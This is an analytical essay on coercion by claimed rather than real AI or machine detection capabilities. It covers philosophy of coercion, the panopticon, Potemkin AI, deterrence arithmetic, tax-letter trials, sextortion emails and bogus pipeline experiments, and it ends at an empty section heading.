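# Coercion through claimed rather than real AI capabilities

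## What coercion by a claimed capability is

Coercion by a claimed capability means trying to change how people behave by telling them what a machine can detect, know or punish, whether or not it can. Polygraph examiners, interrogators, employers, schools and governments make such claims, and much of the best research on the effects of these claims predates modern artificial intelligence (AI). The claimed capability is what people hear or come to believe a system can do. The real capability is what the system does when someone tests it under the conditions in which its owner uses it.

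In an invented example, a call centre manager pins up a notice saying that an AI reviews every call and that agents who are rude to customers will lose their jobs. No such system exists, and nobody opens the call recordings. One agent, who used to snap at a caller once or twice a day, stops doing so.

The notice has that effect only if the agent at least partly believes it, expects a flagged call to reach someone who can and would dismiss her, and would rather keep her job than snap at callers. An agent who believes in the AI but has never seen this manager fire anyone may carry on as before, and so may one who has already resigned. None of these conditions requires the software to exist, so its absence makes no difference on the first day. It may matter later, as experience corrects her estimate of the chance of being caught.

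The notice could also describe a real system. Perhaps the firm bought software that monitors every call but cannot tell rudeness from a bad line. Perhaps the software works up to a point and the manager overstates it: it misses more than he admits, covers only calls in English, or flags calls that no one reviews. Or perhaps every word of the notice is true and the agent has no way to check. She cannot tell these cases apart when she reads the notice. All of them except the true notice are bluffs. A bluff is a claim to be able to detect, know or punish when the speaker cannot do so, or cannot do so to the degree claimed.

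### What it means for a detector to work

Whether a detection system "works" depends on at least two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of innocent cases that it leaves unflagged, and an innocent case that it flags is a false positive.

Suppose the call centre handles 1,000 calls in a day and agents are rude in 50 of them. Software with a sensitivity of 80% flags 40 of the rude calls and misses 10. If its specificity is 90%, it leaves 855 of the 950 polite calls alone and flags the other 95. The manager now has 135 flagged calls, and in about 70% of them the agent did nothing wrong. Yet the software classified 895 calls out of 1,000 correctly, so its vendor can truthfully advertise it as about 90% accurate. (Software that never flagged anything would score 95%.)

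A system that does not work at all flags the guilty and the innocent at the same rate. If that rate is 10%, it flags 5 of the rude calls and 95 of the polite ones, which is exactly as bad for polite agents as the better software was. If there is no system, there are no false positives unless the manager invents some flags to keep up the pretence. A detector that partly works, used by a manager who trusts it, can therefore harm the innocent more than a false claim to have one.

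### Whether an empty threat coerces

Most philosophers who have written on the question think that a notice can coerce people even if the capability it claims does not exist, though they disagree about why.

The modern discussion of coercion starts with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account. P coerces Q into not doing A when P aims to keep Q from doing A and tells Q that, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less desirable than not doing it. Q must also find the claim credible and refrain from A, at least partly to make that consequence less likely. The manager and the agent meet all these conditions, none of which requires P to be able to bring about the consequence.

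Nozick saw that this distinguishes coercion from unfreedom. According to *Coercion* (2026), a class handout on the essay, a successful bluff coerces its target even though the target was free to act all along, because the bluffer had no means of following through. Conversely, someone who does not know that he will be caught and punished if he robs a bank is unfree to rob it, but nobody has coerced him. In the call centre, the notice with no system behind it coerces the agent but leaves her as free as she was. Secret monitoring that works would make her unfree to be rude without coercing her. *Coercion* is hesitant about mock threats, where the speaker is joking or running an experiment, since it sounds strange to say that "you were coerced, but nobody was (really) coercing you". The manager's notice is not a mock threat in that sense, because he wants his staff to believe it and act on it.

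Another school defines coercion by the coercer's power, which makes bluffs harder to explain. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that to coerce is to use a real difference in power to constrain what someone else can do. He considers the objection that a person who gives in to a credible bluff has surely been coerced, even though the bluffer had no such power. He answers that bluffers are free riders. A robber with an unloaded gun frightens people because other robbers have fired loaded ones, and if too many robbers bluffed, such threats could lose their credibility. This seems right, and it explains a good deal about claims concerning machines. Little of the call-centre notice is bluff, however, because the manager really can dismiss people and lacks only the knowledge of whom to dismiss.

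Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard starting point for later work, set a stricter test. A proposal coerces only if it threatens to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights, and only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. By this test, the threatened sanction matters as much as the lie. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that on moralised views like Wertheimer's, an employer who says "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not coerce. The notice about rudeness might therefore not be coercive, but a notice threatening to dismiss anyone the AI overhears discussing a union would be, in a country that protects such talk. Wertheimer also denied that the same facts settle whether "coercion" applies in every context. *Coercion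 and coercive offers* (2026), another class handout, repeats his example that facts sufficient to invalidate a confession may not be enough to relieve a person of responsibility for what she did under pressure.

The most useful definition of coercion for studying machine claims leaves open whether coercion is wrong. On this definition, coercion is getting someone to act by using a threat to make the alternative seem worse, whether or not anyone could carry out the threat. The threat must be what moves the person. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. On most accounts, this victim has not been coerced. The same is true of an agent who laughs at the notice and is polite because she likes her customers.

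The duress defence in criminal law comes close to this view, since it requires that the actor reasonably believed the threat was genuine (*§ 23.01 General Principles*). But whether the threat was empty can still matter a great deal to the remedy. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004) argue in *Credible Coercion* that undoing a coerced bargain can hurt the victim when the threat was real, because a strong party who expects a court to cancel the bargain will carry out the threat instead. Such relief helps when the law can deter people from making threats, or when the threat was not credible, so a court can safely help the victim of a bluff afterwards.

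Deterrence and coercion overlap but differ. Deterrence prevents an act by making its expected consequences seem too bad to risk, and a camera above a till can do that without anyone making a threat. Coercion can also push a person into acting, as when an interrogator forces a suspect to confess.

Deception is harder to separate from coercion. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, compares bluff threats with false warnings and likens the difference to that between robbery and fraud. A colleague who falsely tells the agent that an AI is listening has deceived her. If the manager tells her the same thing and adds that her job depends on it, he has also used his power over her, and the lie extends that power to calls he never hears. Most capability claims similarly combine a description of a machine with a threat.

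Manipulation, in the ordinary sense, steers people through feeling or attention and doesn't have to give them any reason to fear a penalty. A headset light that blinks whenever an agent raises her voice, with no penalty attached, would be closer to manipulation than to coercion. The line between the two is disputed, however. Kiener reports an argument that mirrors in shopping carts in El Paso, meant to make shoppers conscious of their weight, could become coercive through the shame they cause.

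### The panopticon

The best-known model of control through belief is the panopticon, or inspection-house, a building that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described in letters dated 1787 (*The Works of Jeremy Bentham, vol. 4*) and credited to his brother Samuel. Bentham reasoned that an inspector would ideally watch every inmate at every instant. Since that is impossible, the next best thing is for each inmate to have reason to believe he is always being watched and no way to find out otherwise.

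The rest of the design serves that purpose. Cells line the outside of a circular building and the inspector's lodge stands at the centre. Each cell has an outer window that lets light through towards the lodge, and only a thin iron grating on the inner side. Blinds cover the lodge windows. Bentham realised that light shining through the lodge would still show whether anyone was inside, so he divided it with partitions and staggered them so that an open door would not let light through. He also proposed a tin speaking tube from each cell to the lodge, in part so that one prisoner would not notice when the inspector was busy with another.

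*Discipline & Punish* (Foucault, 1977) draws a general account of power from the panopticon. Power there is visible, because the tower is always in view, and unverifiable, because the inmate cannot tell whether anyone is watching. Surveillance therefore has a permanent effect even though the watching is intermittent. The inmate applies the constraint to himself, and in this way "a real subjection is born mechanically from a fictitious relation". It hardly matters who sits in the tower, and the director's family, visitors or servants would do.

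That formula fits the call centre very well, perhaps better than it fits the building. Bentham's design put a real inspector in the tower some of the time, with a clear view and the means to punish. An inmate who thought "he may be watching me now" would have been correct. The panopticon is therefore a case of a true claim that the watched person cannot check. It doesn't show what happens when the tower is permanently empty and repeated offences go unpunished. It also leaves little room for false positives, because an inspector who looks into a lit cell sees what the prisoner is doing, whereas software that infers rudeness or lying can be wrong. Foucault was also interpreting a design. The authorities rejected Bentham's penitentiary after years of delay, so there was no record of inmates' behaviour to show how strong the effect would have been.

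### Potemkin AI

Jathan Sadowski, a researcher at Monash University, updated the idea in 2018 in *Potemkin AI*, published in Real Life. He used the title as a name for services that purport to run on sophisticated software while people do the work out of sight. The name comes from the Russian minister who built fake villages to impress Catherine II. Sadowski's model case is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled in 1770. Before each exhibition, Kempelen opened the cabinet to show the gears while a human chess master hid behind them.

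Sadowski uses the open cabinet to distinguish Potemkin AI from a "black box". The owner of a black box hides how it works, whereas Kempelen gave his audience a false explanation. Sadowski finds two motives for such lies, profit and power. His example of the power motive is the camera network in Chinese cities. He quotes New York Times reporting that teams of people were still sorting photos and data by hand while the authorities campaigned to convince the public that the high-tech security state was already in place. He calls this an effective way to build a panopticon, because people fear a tireless machine more than analysts who get tired and make mistakes.

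Sadowski adds to Foucault a deliberate falsehood and someone who gains from it. Potemkin AI is mostly an exaggeration of a real capability and seldom a complete fabrication. Hidden workers are a real capability, though a slower and patchier one, and a jaywalker whom a clerk identifies from a photograph still has to pay the fine. Sadowski also writes that, for purposes of discipline, whether the AI is real matters less than whether people believe in it. This empirical claim is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how belief affects anyone's conduct.

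### Why AI suits bluffing

People bluffed about what machines could do long before AI. Researchers have done it too. In a procedure called the bogus pipeline, they falsely tell participants that a device can reveal their true answers. AI makes this kind of bluff easier for several reasons.

The workings of a claimed AI system are hidden. Real Life's essay points to technical language that only a small group of experts can read and to companies that protect their algorithms as trade secrets. If an agent asked how the AI judges rudeness and was refused an explanation, the agent still couldn't tell whether the system was real, because the owner of a genuine system might refuse too.

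AI also removes the limit Bentham started with, that an inspector cannot watch everyone at once. At six minutes each, 1,000 calls take 100 hours to hear, which is a full day's work for more than a dozen people. Staff who are told that supervisors listen to every call can see whether there are enough supervisors to do it, but they cannot check software's capacity that way. The claim can therefore grow from "someone may be listening" to "something is always listening" and remain plausible.

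False claims about AI capabilities also gain credibility from real systems. Anderson remarks that a threat based on powers unfamiliar to the target may fail to convince, however frightened the target ought to be. AI is now familiar and its abilities keep rising, so a claim that would have sounded like science fiction some years ago may now be true of another firm's system. Real systems also lend credibility to systems that attempt quite different tasks. *Fake AI*, a book on fake and deeply flawed systems, warns that progress on narrow tasks such as recognising objects does not automatically carry over to others, and that people easily and often conflate AI's real and imagined gains. Someone who has seen a program transcribe speech almost perfectly may well believe that another program can detect lies from a person's voice.

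The agent could test the claim by being rude once and waiting, but if the notice is true, she may lose her job. If nothing happens, she hasn't learned much, because software with a sensitivity of 80% misses one rude call in five, and a manager need not act on every flag.

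## How a bluff about detection takes hold and wears out

One unpunished outburst doesn't prove to the call-centre agent that the notice is a bluff, but it should lower her estimate of the risk. A simple model from the economics of crime shows by how much. In this model a person obeys a rule when

p × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Here p is the perceived detection probability, her own estimate of the chance of being caught. The formula doesn't include the real chance, so the notice can work even if there is no system behind it.

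Suppose that breaking the rule is worth 100 to her and that the penalty would cost her 1,000. She then obeys if p is above 0.10. She thinks the manager would catch 2% of violations without the system, through complaints or luck, and 90% with it. If c is her credence that the system is real (the probability she gives to its being real), then

p = 0.02 × (1 − c) + 0.90 × c = 0.02 + 0.88c

and p passes 0.10 once c is above about 9%. She can think the notice is nine times as likely to be false as true and still do what it says.

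Such a weak belief is enough only because the penalty is much larger than the gain. If the manager could do no more than give her a reprimand that cost her 200, p would have to exceed 0.50, and she would need to be about 55% sure that the system was real. A bluff about detection therefore works best for someone with the power to punish severely.

### How the belief wears out

Now the agent sees a colleague snap at a caller, and nothing happens to him. The chance of that was 10% if the system is real and 98% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, she should multiply the odds that the system is real by 0.10/0.98, which cuts them to about a tenth of what they were. If she started at c = 0.5, p drops from 0.46 to about 0.101, which is just enough to keep her polite. A second such sighting cuts p to about 0.03, and the bluff fails because that is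 too low to keep her polite.

A manager who claimed to catch only 30% of violations would start with less deterrence but keep it for longer. Each unpunished violation would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.70/0.98, a small reduction because a system that worked as claimed would still miss 70% of violations.

| Violations she has seen go unpunished | p if the notice claims 90% detection | p if the notice claims 30% detection |
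|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.095 |

The modest claim still works after two sightings of an unpunished violation but fails at the third. Its weakness is that it needs an initial credence of about 29% to work at all, though people may also find it easier to believe. Higher initial trust prolongs the modest claim much more than the bold one. An agent who began 90% sure of the system would still give up on the bold claim after two unpunished violations, but would keep believing the modest claim after nine.

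Punishing a violation has the opposite effect. Under the bold claim, it multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.02, or 45. Even after two unpunished violations, one punished violation would bring p back up to about 0.30. A manager with no system still catches 2% of violations by ordinary means, so he can eventually dismiss someone and credit the AI.

This account depends most on the assumption that people see violations go unpunished. If everyone obeys the notice, nobody learns that it is a bluff, and it can last indefinitely. It can also last if penalties are private or arrive months later, because a week without visible penalties is then weak evidence of a bluff. Repeated contact matters too. Students who sit remotely proctored exams every term have time to learn, but an arrestee who faces voice stress software in a single jail interview does not.

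The arithmetic also treats each sighting as independent. A real system that covers only calls in English would miss the same Spanish-speaking colleague every day, so after the first few misses, further ones would add little evidence about whether the system exists. Finally, the model assumes that people weigh probabilities roughly as the formula requires, but the field evidence suggests that many do not.

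### Why honest and bluffing authorities post the same notice

A manager with a working system and a manager without one can print the same notice at the same cost. Economists call it pooling when both kinds of sender choose the same message. The reader's credence then has to come from elsewhere, mainly from how common real systems are among the people who make such claims. Anderson describes bluffers as free riders, and the example leaves room for many of them. A credence of just over 9% is enough, so the notices would still work if nine in ten were bluffs.

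By this reasoning, tax authorities that claim to use AI are in a strong position. An article from the IGC, a research centre on economic growth, cites a finding that 80% of tax authorities had deployed AI-based processes by the end of 2025 or were close to doing so, so a taxpayer who reads that an algorithm chooses whom to audit would be sensible to believe it. But the Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, reports that the US tax agency left 65 of its AI uses out of its public database because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects. Nobody outside the agency could tell whether a claim about one of those uses was true or invented.

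A signal separates the honest from the bluffers when it is much harder for bluffers to send, as catching people is. Dilme and Garrett (2015) study why offending falls for a while after the police publicise a success, an effect known as residual deterrence. They attribute it to the cost of moving enforcement resources around. An agency that has just caught someone probably still has its officers in place, which gives offenders a reason to hold off for a time, whereas a notice alone doesn't show that any officers are there.

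A demonstration can also distinguish a real system from a bluff. The call-centre manager could invite staff to record twenty test calls, some of them rude, and have the software pick out the rude ones. With a good system this would take an afternoon, while a bluffer would need a hidden person listening to the calls, as Kempelen hid his chess master. But an honest manager whose software catches only half of the rude calls may also refuse, since staff would learn how often they could be rude without being caught.

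### Telling people where the detector is

An authority with too few inspectors can increase deterrence without lying by being selective about which truths it tells. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used the policing of speeders as a metaphor for exams and asked when an authority should announce exactly what it will check. His answer depends on how hard it is to learn and how expensive it is to monitor. He concluded that for students who find learning hard, teachers should announce exactly what the test will require.

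Suppose the call-centre manager really can listen to 5% of calls, and the agents know it. If he spreads his listening over the whole week, p is 0.05, which is below the 0.10 needed to deter rudeness. If he announces that he will do all of it on Mondays and Tuesdays, p rises to 0.125 on those two days and everyone is polite, but nothing deters rudeness on the other three. If he can listen to 15% of calls, he should keep quiet about when he listens, because p is then above 0.10 all week and an announcement would only tell agents when they were safe.

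Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, worked out the general case. In their model, a person who gains x from an offence commits it if x − pT > 0, where p is the chance of being caught and T is the penalty. This is the reverse of the compliance formula. They illustrate it with 100 citizens, 50 of whom never offend and 50 of whom offend unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, all 50 potential offenders offend. If half of each group has brown eyes and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else, the crime rate falls from 50% to 25%. Whether such a crackdown works better than random checks depends on how the benefits of offending vary across the population, but the police never need more than two levels of intensity. The crackdown also fails if people can easily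 move to the unchecked group.

Nobody in that model is fooled, and the researchers contrast it with an older view among criminologists that a crackdown is a psychological bluff. They tested the model on speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police announced the stretch of motorway and a six-hour window, hid the radar machine, and apparently always carried out the announced checks. The researchers estimated that a driver's chance of being monitored was between 20% and 24% during an announced check and under 2% otherwise. Announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by between 2% and 19%, depending on the road and the statistical model. That is a modest reduction, given that the risk of being monitored was at least fourteen times as high. Some drivers may not have heard the announcements, and only 3% to 5% of drivers were speeding on unannounced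 days.

### How police crackdowns decay

Tilley (2004) explains in *Using Crackdowns Constructively in Crime Reduction* that the criminologist Lawrence Sherman saw a crackdown as a form of police bluffing, because a burst of activity in one place makes the police seem to be everywhere. Eeckhout and colleagues argue against this view. Sherman recommended publicising crackdowns, ending them in secret, and not using the bluff so often that it stops working.

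Of the 18 crackdowns he reviewed in 1990, 15 deterred offences at first. In most of the long ones the effect soon began to fade, sometimes while the police were still there. This is roughly what the model predicts if publicity pushes p above its true level and experience then corrects it. Five of the studies also had data from after the crackdown, and these showed that deterrence continued when the police had gone, in two cases for longer than the crackdown had lasted. That is also consistent with the model, since people who have stopped offending don't find out that the police have left.

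These were mostly before-and-after comparisons, and Sherman himself warned in *Attacking Crime* (1992) that each such study is essentially an anecdote. Later experiments support the decay better than the long after-effect. *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (2012) found that when Philadelphia police put foot patrols on violent street corners, the deterrent effect decayed in areas patrolled for 22 weeks but not in those patrolled for 12. Neither group showed any deterrence after the patrols ended. Barnes, Williams and colleagues, in *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, did find an after-effect, on a much shorter timescale. Each day for 248 days, they randomly assigned 15 crime hot spots to have a targeted patrol or not, and the after-effect was greatest when the police had been away for four days. The two results may be compatible if the belief that police are around lasts for days,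 not months.

The effect should last longer when people learn more slowly. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) used an experimental crackdown on drunk driving in Rajasthan, India, to estimate a model in which offenders learn where enforcement is only by taking the risk. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers*, drivers knew that the police lacked the resources to keep up the checks for ever. But the police didn't announce the checkpoints, and the experiment randomised where and how often they appeared, so drivers found it hard to tell when it was safe to drink and drive again. Night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%.

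In all of these cases officers really were on the street, so people were losing an exaggerated impression of real enforcement. A bluff with no enforcement behind it should fade at least as fast wherever people can see others break the rules and go unpunished.

### What tax letters do to taxpayers

Tax authorities can test the compliance formula more directly by randomly varying what they tell taxpayers and then comparing what those taxpayers pay. Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, did this with Uruguay's tax authority, which sent certified letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in 2015. Everything in the letters was true. Some letters contained only routine information, while others added a paragraph stating the probability of an audit and the usual penalty for evasion. That paragraph raised value added tax payments by about 7.0% over the following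 year. In the second year the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant.

This result fits the formula, but firms' responses to different stated odds do not. The researchers calculated the odds in each letter from a random sample of fifty similar firms, so one letter might give a 2% chance of an audit and another 25%. Firms told of low odds raised their payments about as much as firms told of high odds. In a separate group of firms already shortlisted for audit, letters announcing a 50% chance produced no reliably larger payments than letters announcing 25%. The researchers' preferred version of the standard economic model predicts that each extra percentage point in the chance of an audit should raise payments by about 4.5%. The data from the letters with audit statistics ruled out an effect above about 0.4%.

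In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no information about audits put their chance of one at 40.7% on average, when the real figure was about 11.7%. Firms that had received the audit statistics put it at 35.2%. The letter had apparently lowered their estimate, yet they paid more tax. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that mentioning audits frightens people, who then pay little attention to the odds, much as a scarecrow frightens birds. The survey is weaker evidence than the finding that firms didn't react to the odds stated in their letters, because it rests on about 500 responses and a firm that has started to pay its taxes properly may have good reason to expect fewer audits.

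If people elsewhere react the same way, a bluffer gains little by claiming 90% detection, because a vaguer warning would frighten people just as much and take longer to disprove. But no letter in Uruguay stated odds above 50%, and none was false, so the experiment cannot show how people would have reacted to a false claim of much higher odds.

The letter closest to a claim about an algorithm told firms that the authority "uses data on thousands of taxpayers" to detect likely evaders, and that evading tax doubled the chance of an audit. It raised payments by 7.1%, practically the same as a letter with plain audit statistics. The survey suggests that firms already knew that evasion attracts audits, so claiming a new way to detect it might have a larger effect. A letter about public services such as schools and police cars raised payments by 5.1% in the first year, but the effect was gone by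 the second. Threats therefore raised payments slightly more than this appeal at first, and their advantage came mainly from lasting longer.

In a newer, similar trial, Dong, Satyadini and Sinning (2025, *Location Matters*) assigned 12,000 small businesses in Indonesia to receive a deterrence letter, an information letter, a letter about public goods, or nothing. All three letters improved compliance, and the deterrence letter again improved it most.

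### Sextortion, a bluff that needs few believers

A sextortion email claims that the sender has compromising pictures or video of the recipient, often from the recipient's own webcam, and will send them to the recipient's contacts unless he pays in Bitcoin. Unlike a tax office, which can punish people and will still be there next year, the sender usually has no recordings and no lasting relationship with the recipient. The compliance formula applies with slight changes. If the demand is $500 and the recipient would pay $10,000 to avoid exposure, paying looks worthwhile once he thinks the threat is more than 5% likely to be real, provided he also trusts the sender to keep quiet afterwards.

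Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) studied 4,340,736 of these emails in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*. A security company's spam filter had caught them between October 2018 and February 2019. The researchers extracted the Bitcoin addresses and traced the payments on Bitcoin's public ledger. After removing unrelated transactions, they estimated that revenue was at least about $1.3 million over 11 months and concluded that a single entity probably controlled the finances of most of the campaigns. An earlier report had found demands of $250 to $550. If those were typical, the total represents about 2,400 to 5,200 payments.

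This sample doesn't show what share of recipients believed the threat, because the filter stopped every email in it and the payments came from people who had received other messages with the same payment addresses. The share was probably tiny, but that hardly matters to a sender whose costs are close to nothing. It also hardly matters that recipients who ignore the deadline soon discover that the threat was empty, because by then the sender is writing to other people.

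The emails contained a clue that the spammers were bluffing, because they reused their Bitcoin addresses. One address reportedly appeared in three million messages. A blackmailer with real recordings would need to know which victims had paid, and that would be very difficult with so many demands on one address. A message that quoted the recipient's password would be more convincing, although anyone with a stolen list of passwords could write one.

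### Checking a claim

Two recipients who compared their emails could see that the address was shared, which neither could see alone. Similarly, suppose two agents in the call centre have each seen a different violation go unpunished. If they keep it to themselves, each has p at about 0.101 and stays polite. If they tell each other, p falls to about 0.03 for both and the bluff stops working. A bluffing manager therefore has a reason to forbid staff to discuss the monitoring, as does a manager whose real system has gaps.

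States have a harder problem, since they can't easily test a rival's claimed weapon or exchange information with its victims. In late 2022, for example, Chinese researchers claimed that the basic quantum computers of the day could in theory break the encryption that protects private messages and satellite data. Some experts doubted it, but such a claim can lead a rival to spend heavily on research even if it is false. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called SciFy (Scientific Feasibility) that uses AI to judge such claims quickly.

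Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims*, published in 2026, describes how the tools work. One team's system breaks a claim into parts that it can check separately. For example, self-repairing armour would need a material that stays solid in both the tropics and the Arctic, and a simulation may show that the claimed material would melt on a hot day. Another team's system, Farscape, uses AI agents to gather evidence, rank its importance and combine their verdicts into an overall rating.

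In the first trial, the teams had 48 hours to assess claims in materials science. All reached "moderate" agreement with human experts, which was DARPA's target. A member of one team recalled that the experts changed their assessments 19% of the time after seeing the AI's analysis, though DARPA was still compiling the official figures. Agreement with experts is a limited test, because the experts can be wrong.

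A feasibility check also answers only part of the target's question. If it shows that a claimed capability is impossible, c should fall to nearly zero, and the threat should lose nearly all its force. But the rival may not have the capability even if it is possible. SciFy would pass the call-centre notice, since software that reviews every call is feasible, but the agent would still need to find out whether her manager had bought any.

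## What people report when told a machine can read their true answers

Psychologists have been running bogus pipeline experiments with control groups for more than fifty years. They ask about things people may prefer to hide, and participants usually risk nothing worse than the embarrassment of looking like liars. The experiments therefore show how a claimed capability can affect what people report when there is very little punishment behind it.

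### How the procedure works

In *The Bogus Pipeline*, Jones and Sigall (1971) wanted to avoid the faults of ordinary rating scales. People filling in these scales tend to be generous, want the researcher to think well of them, try to give the answer he hopes for, or don't think very hard. Jones and Sigall assumed that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine", so anyone who believed the machine worked would try to predict its reading accurately.

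In a version that Sigall and Page developed, the participant first answered five harmless questions about films and music. The experimenter left the completed questionnaire on a table beside a slightly open door, and an accomplice in the corridor copied the answers.

The experimenter then seated the participant at a console with a steering wheel that moved a pointer along a scale from −3 to 3. He attached electrodes to the participant's forearms and locked the wheel. He said that an adapted electromyograph (EMG), an instrument that records faint muscle signals, would detect the participant's first impulse to turn the wheel before the participant could distort it. Electromyographs exist, but this one could not detect such impulses.

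The experimenter then gave a rigged demonstration, reading out the five questions again. After each one, a supposed computer flashed its lights and made a noise, and the needle on a meter swung to a number. The accomplice, now in another room, was moving the needle to match the answers he had copied. On one question the experimenter invited the participant to try to fool the machine, but the needle still showed his real opinion. When the experimenter and participant compared the readings with the questionnaire, every one was correct.

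Finally, the experimenter hid the meter behind a shield and moved on to the questions he cared about. He asked the participant to predict the machine's reading for each one, supposedly to find out how well people knew their own feelings, and promised that the participant could check the predictions afterwards. He used these predictions as the data. A control group answered the same questions without being told that a machine could check their answers.

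Like the chess master hidden in Kempelen's machine, the accomplice secretly did the work credited to the device. The demonstration gave participants apparent first-hand evidence that the machine worked, which a notice on a call-centre wall cannot do. Another experimenter, Cooper, already had participants' answers to a questionnaire from earlier in the semester. He announced each person's supposed reading on legalising marijuana over earphones and asked whether it sounded accurate. Most agreed, often in amazement, while the others listened. If someone disagreed, Cooper pretended to adjust the equipment and tried a second question, so that the miss seemed to be a calibration problem rather than a reason to doubt the machine.

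### An early result on prejudice

Sigall and Page used their EMG to study racial stereotypes among 60 white men. Half of the men rated how characteristic 22 traits were of "Americans", and the other half rated the same traits for "Negroes", the term in use at the time. In each group, some predicted the machine's readings and the others filled in an ordinary form. Jones and Sigall give the average ratings for two traits, on a scale where 3 meant characteristic and −3 uncharacteristic.

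| Trait and group | Ordinary form | Predicted machine reading |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, "Americans" | −0.27 | 0.60 |
| Honest, "Negroes" | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Lazy, "Americans" | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Lazy, "Negroes" | −0.73 | 0.60 |

The men rated Black people as the more honest group by 0.94 points on the ordinary form, but as the less honest group by 0.93 with the machine. Each average came from only about 15 men, but a reversal this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The men also rated "Americans" more favorably with the machine, so it didn't simply make them harsher.

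It is tempting to conclude that the machine exposed the prejudice that the form had let people hide. Jones and Sigall warned against accepting that too quickly, and offered two other explanations. Participants may have had no exact opinion, only a range of acceptable answers, and chosen the end of the range that was safer to be wrong about. A man who predicts a bigoted reading and turns out to be fairly tolerant is less embarrassed than one who claims tolerance and turns out to be a bigot. (This doesn't easily explain the kinder ratings of "Americans".)

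Alternatively, both groups may have answered honestly, but to different questions. Men filling in the form reported what they thought, while those at the machine guessed what their bodies would reveal. A man who had heard that people have unconscious prejudices might predict a bad reading for himself, whatever he felt. Jones and Sigall also pointed out that nobody had tried the obvious, simpler alternative of taking people aside and asking them to be completely candid.

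In *The bogus pipeline*, Ostrom (1973) compared the procedure with conventional rating scales and found no demonstrated advantage, except possibly greater sensitivity. In 1976, Cherry, Byrne and Mitchell went further and suggested that the machine might cause socially desirable answers instead of preventing them. In 1978, Gaes, Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi published a critical reanalysis of that study.

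### How large the effect is

*Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) pooled 31 studies in a meta-analysis. *A Not So Bogus Pipeline* (Elliott, Egan and Grubin, 2017) gives the average effect in those studies as d = 0.41, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.49. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At 0.41, the average person facing the machine gives a less flattering answer than about 66% of the control group. About two-thirds of the studies found a shift in that direction.

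Roese and Jamieson also found a larger effect when the instructions asked people to guess the machine's output. They concluded that the procedure moves answers towards the truth, citing earlier indirect evidence as well as their own results. The guessing result could support either side. Guessing may make people more conscious that the machine could contradict them, and so more honest. But an instruction to guess is also the one most likely to draw out people's theories about what such machines find.

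More studies of attitudes cannot settle this, because nobody has an independent measure of how prejudiced a person really is. The question is easier to settle when the researcher knows the right answer.

### A cheat in every group

Elliott and colleagues designed their study so that they would know the true answers. They recruited undergraduates at an English university, supposedly for research on group performance, and offered the highest-scoring group £500 for a charity of its choice. Each group of five to ten included a confederate. One task was a list of anagrams that people had to solve in order, and the third had no solution, so no honest player could get past it. While the researcher was out of the room, the confederate told the others that he or she had skipped it to raise the group's total.

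About four weeks later the students came back one at a time. The researcher said that some groups had suspiciously high scores and asked each student whether they or anyone in their group had tried to cheat. She questioned 42 students without any apparatus and attached parts of a real polygraph to the other 99. She told 50 of those 99 that it was nearly 100% accurate at detecting lies and the other 49 that it was accurate 75% of the time. To make this believable, she had them answer yes to two questions, though the true answer to one was no, and then showed them a fabricated screenshot that seemed to tell the lie from the truth.

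| What students heard about the machine | Number of students | Share who disclosed the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 42 | 36% |
| 75% accurate | 49 | 76% |
| Nearly 100% accurate | 50 | 86% |

Both claims produced far more disclosure than no machine. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but with groups of this size, the bolder claim could have added as much as 26 percentage points or done slightly worse. The results still show that a bluff can work without claiming that the machine is infallible. In the compliance formula, a stated 75% may already have put p above the level at which most students would rather own up, leaving few for the bolder claim to persuade. Firms in Uruguay likewise responded about as much to low audit odds as to high ones.

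Almost all the disclosures came before the machine gave a verdict. The researcher told the 21 students who denied any cheating that they had failed the test, and asked again. Only two changed their answer, both in the "nearly 100%" group. Some of the rest may have missed the confederate's remark.

Every group contained a cheat, so the students who disclosed it were telling the truth. But because there was no group without one, a machine that frightened everybody into saying yes would have produced the same results. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether innocent people would have invented something. They also did not check whether students believed the stated accuracy. The paper appeared in the journal of the American Polygraph Association, where Grubin was an associate editor, and it argues that polygraph examiners can obtain disclosures without exaggerating what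 their machine can do. The experiment gives that argument limited support, because the students had little to lose by telling the truth.

At the end, the researcher explained the deception and asked students to keep quiet about it until the study was over, because anyone who had heard about it might not be fooled. A manager who is bluffing has the same reason to forbid his staff to compare notes.

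### Answers checked against saliva and breath

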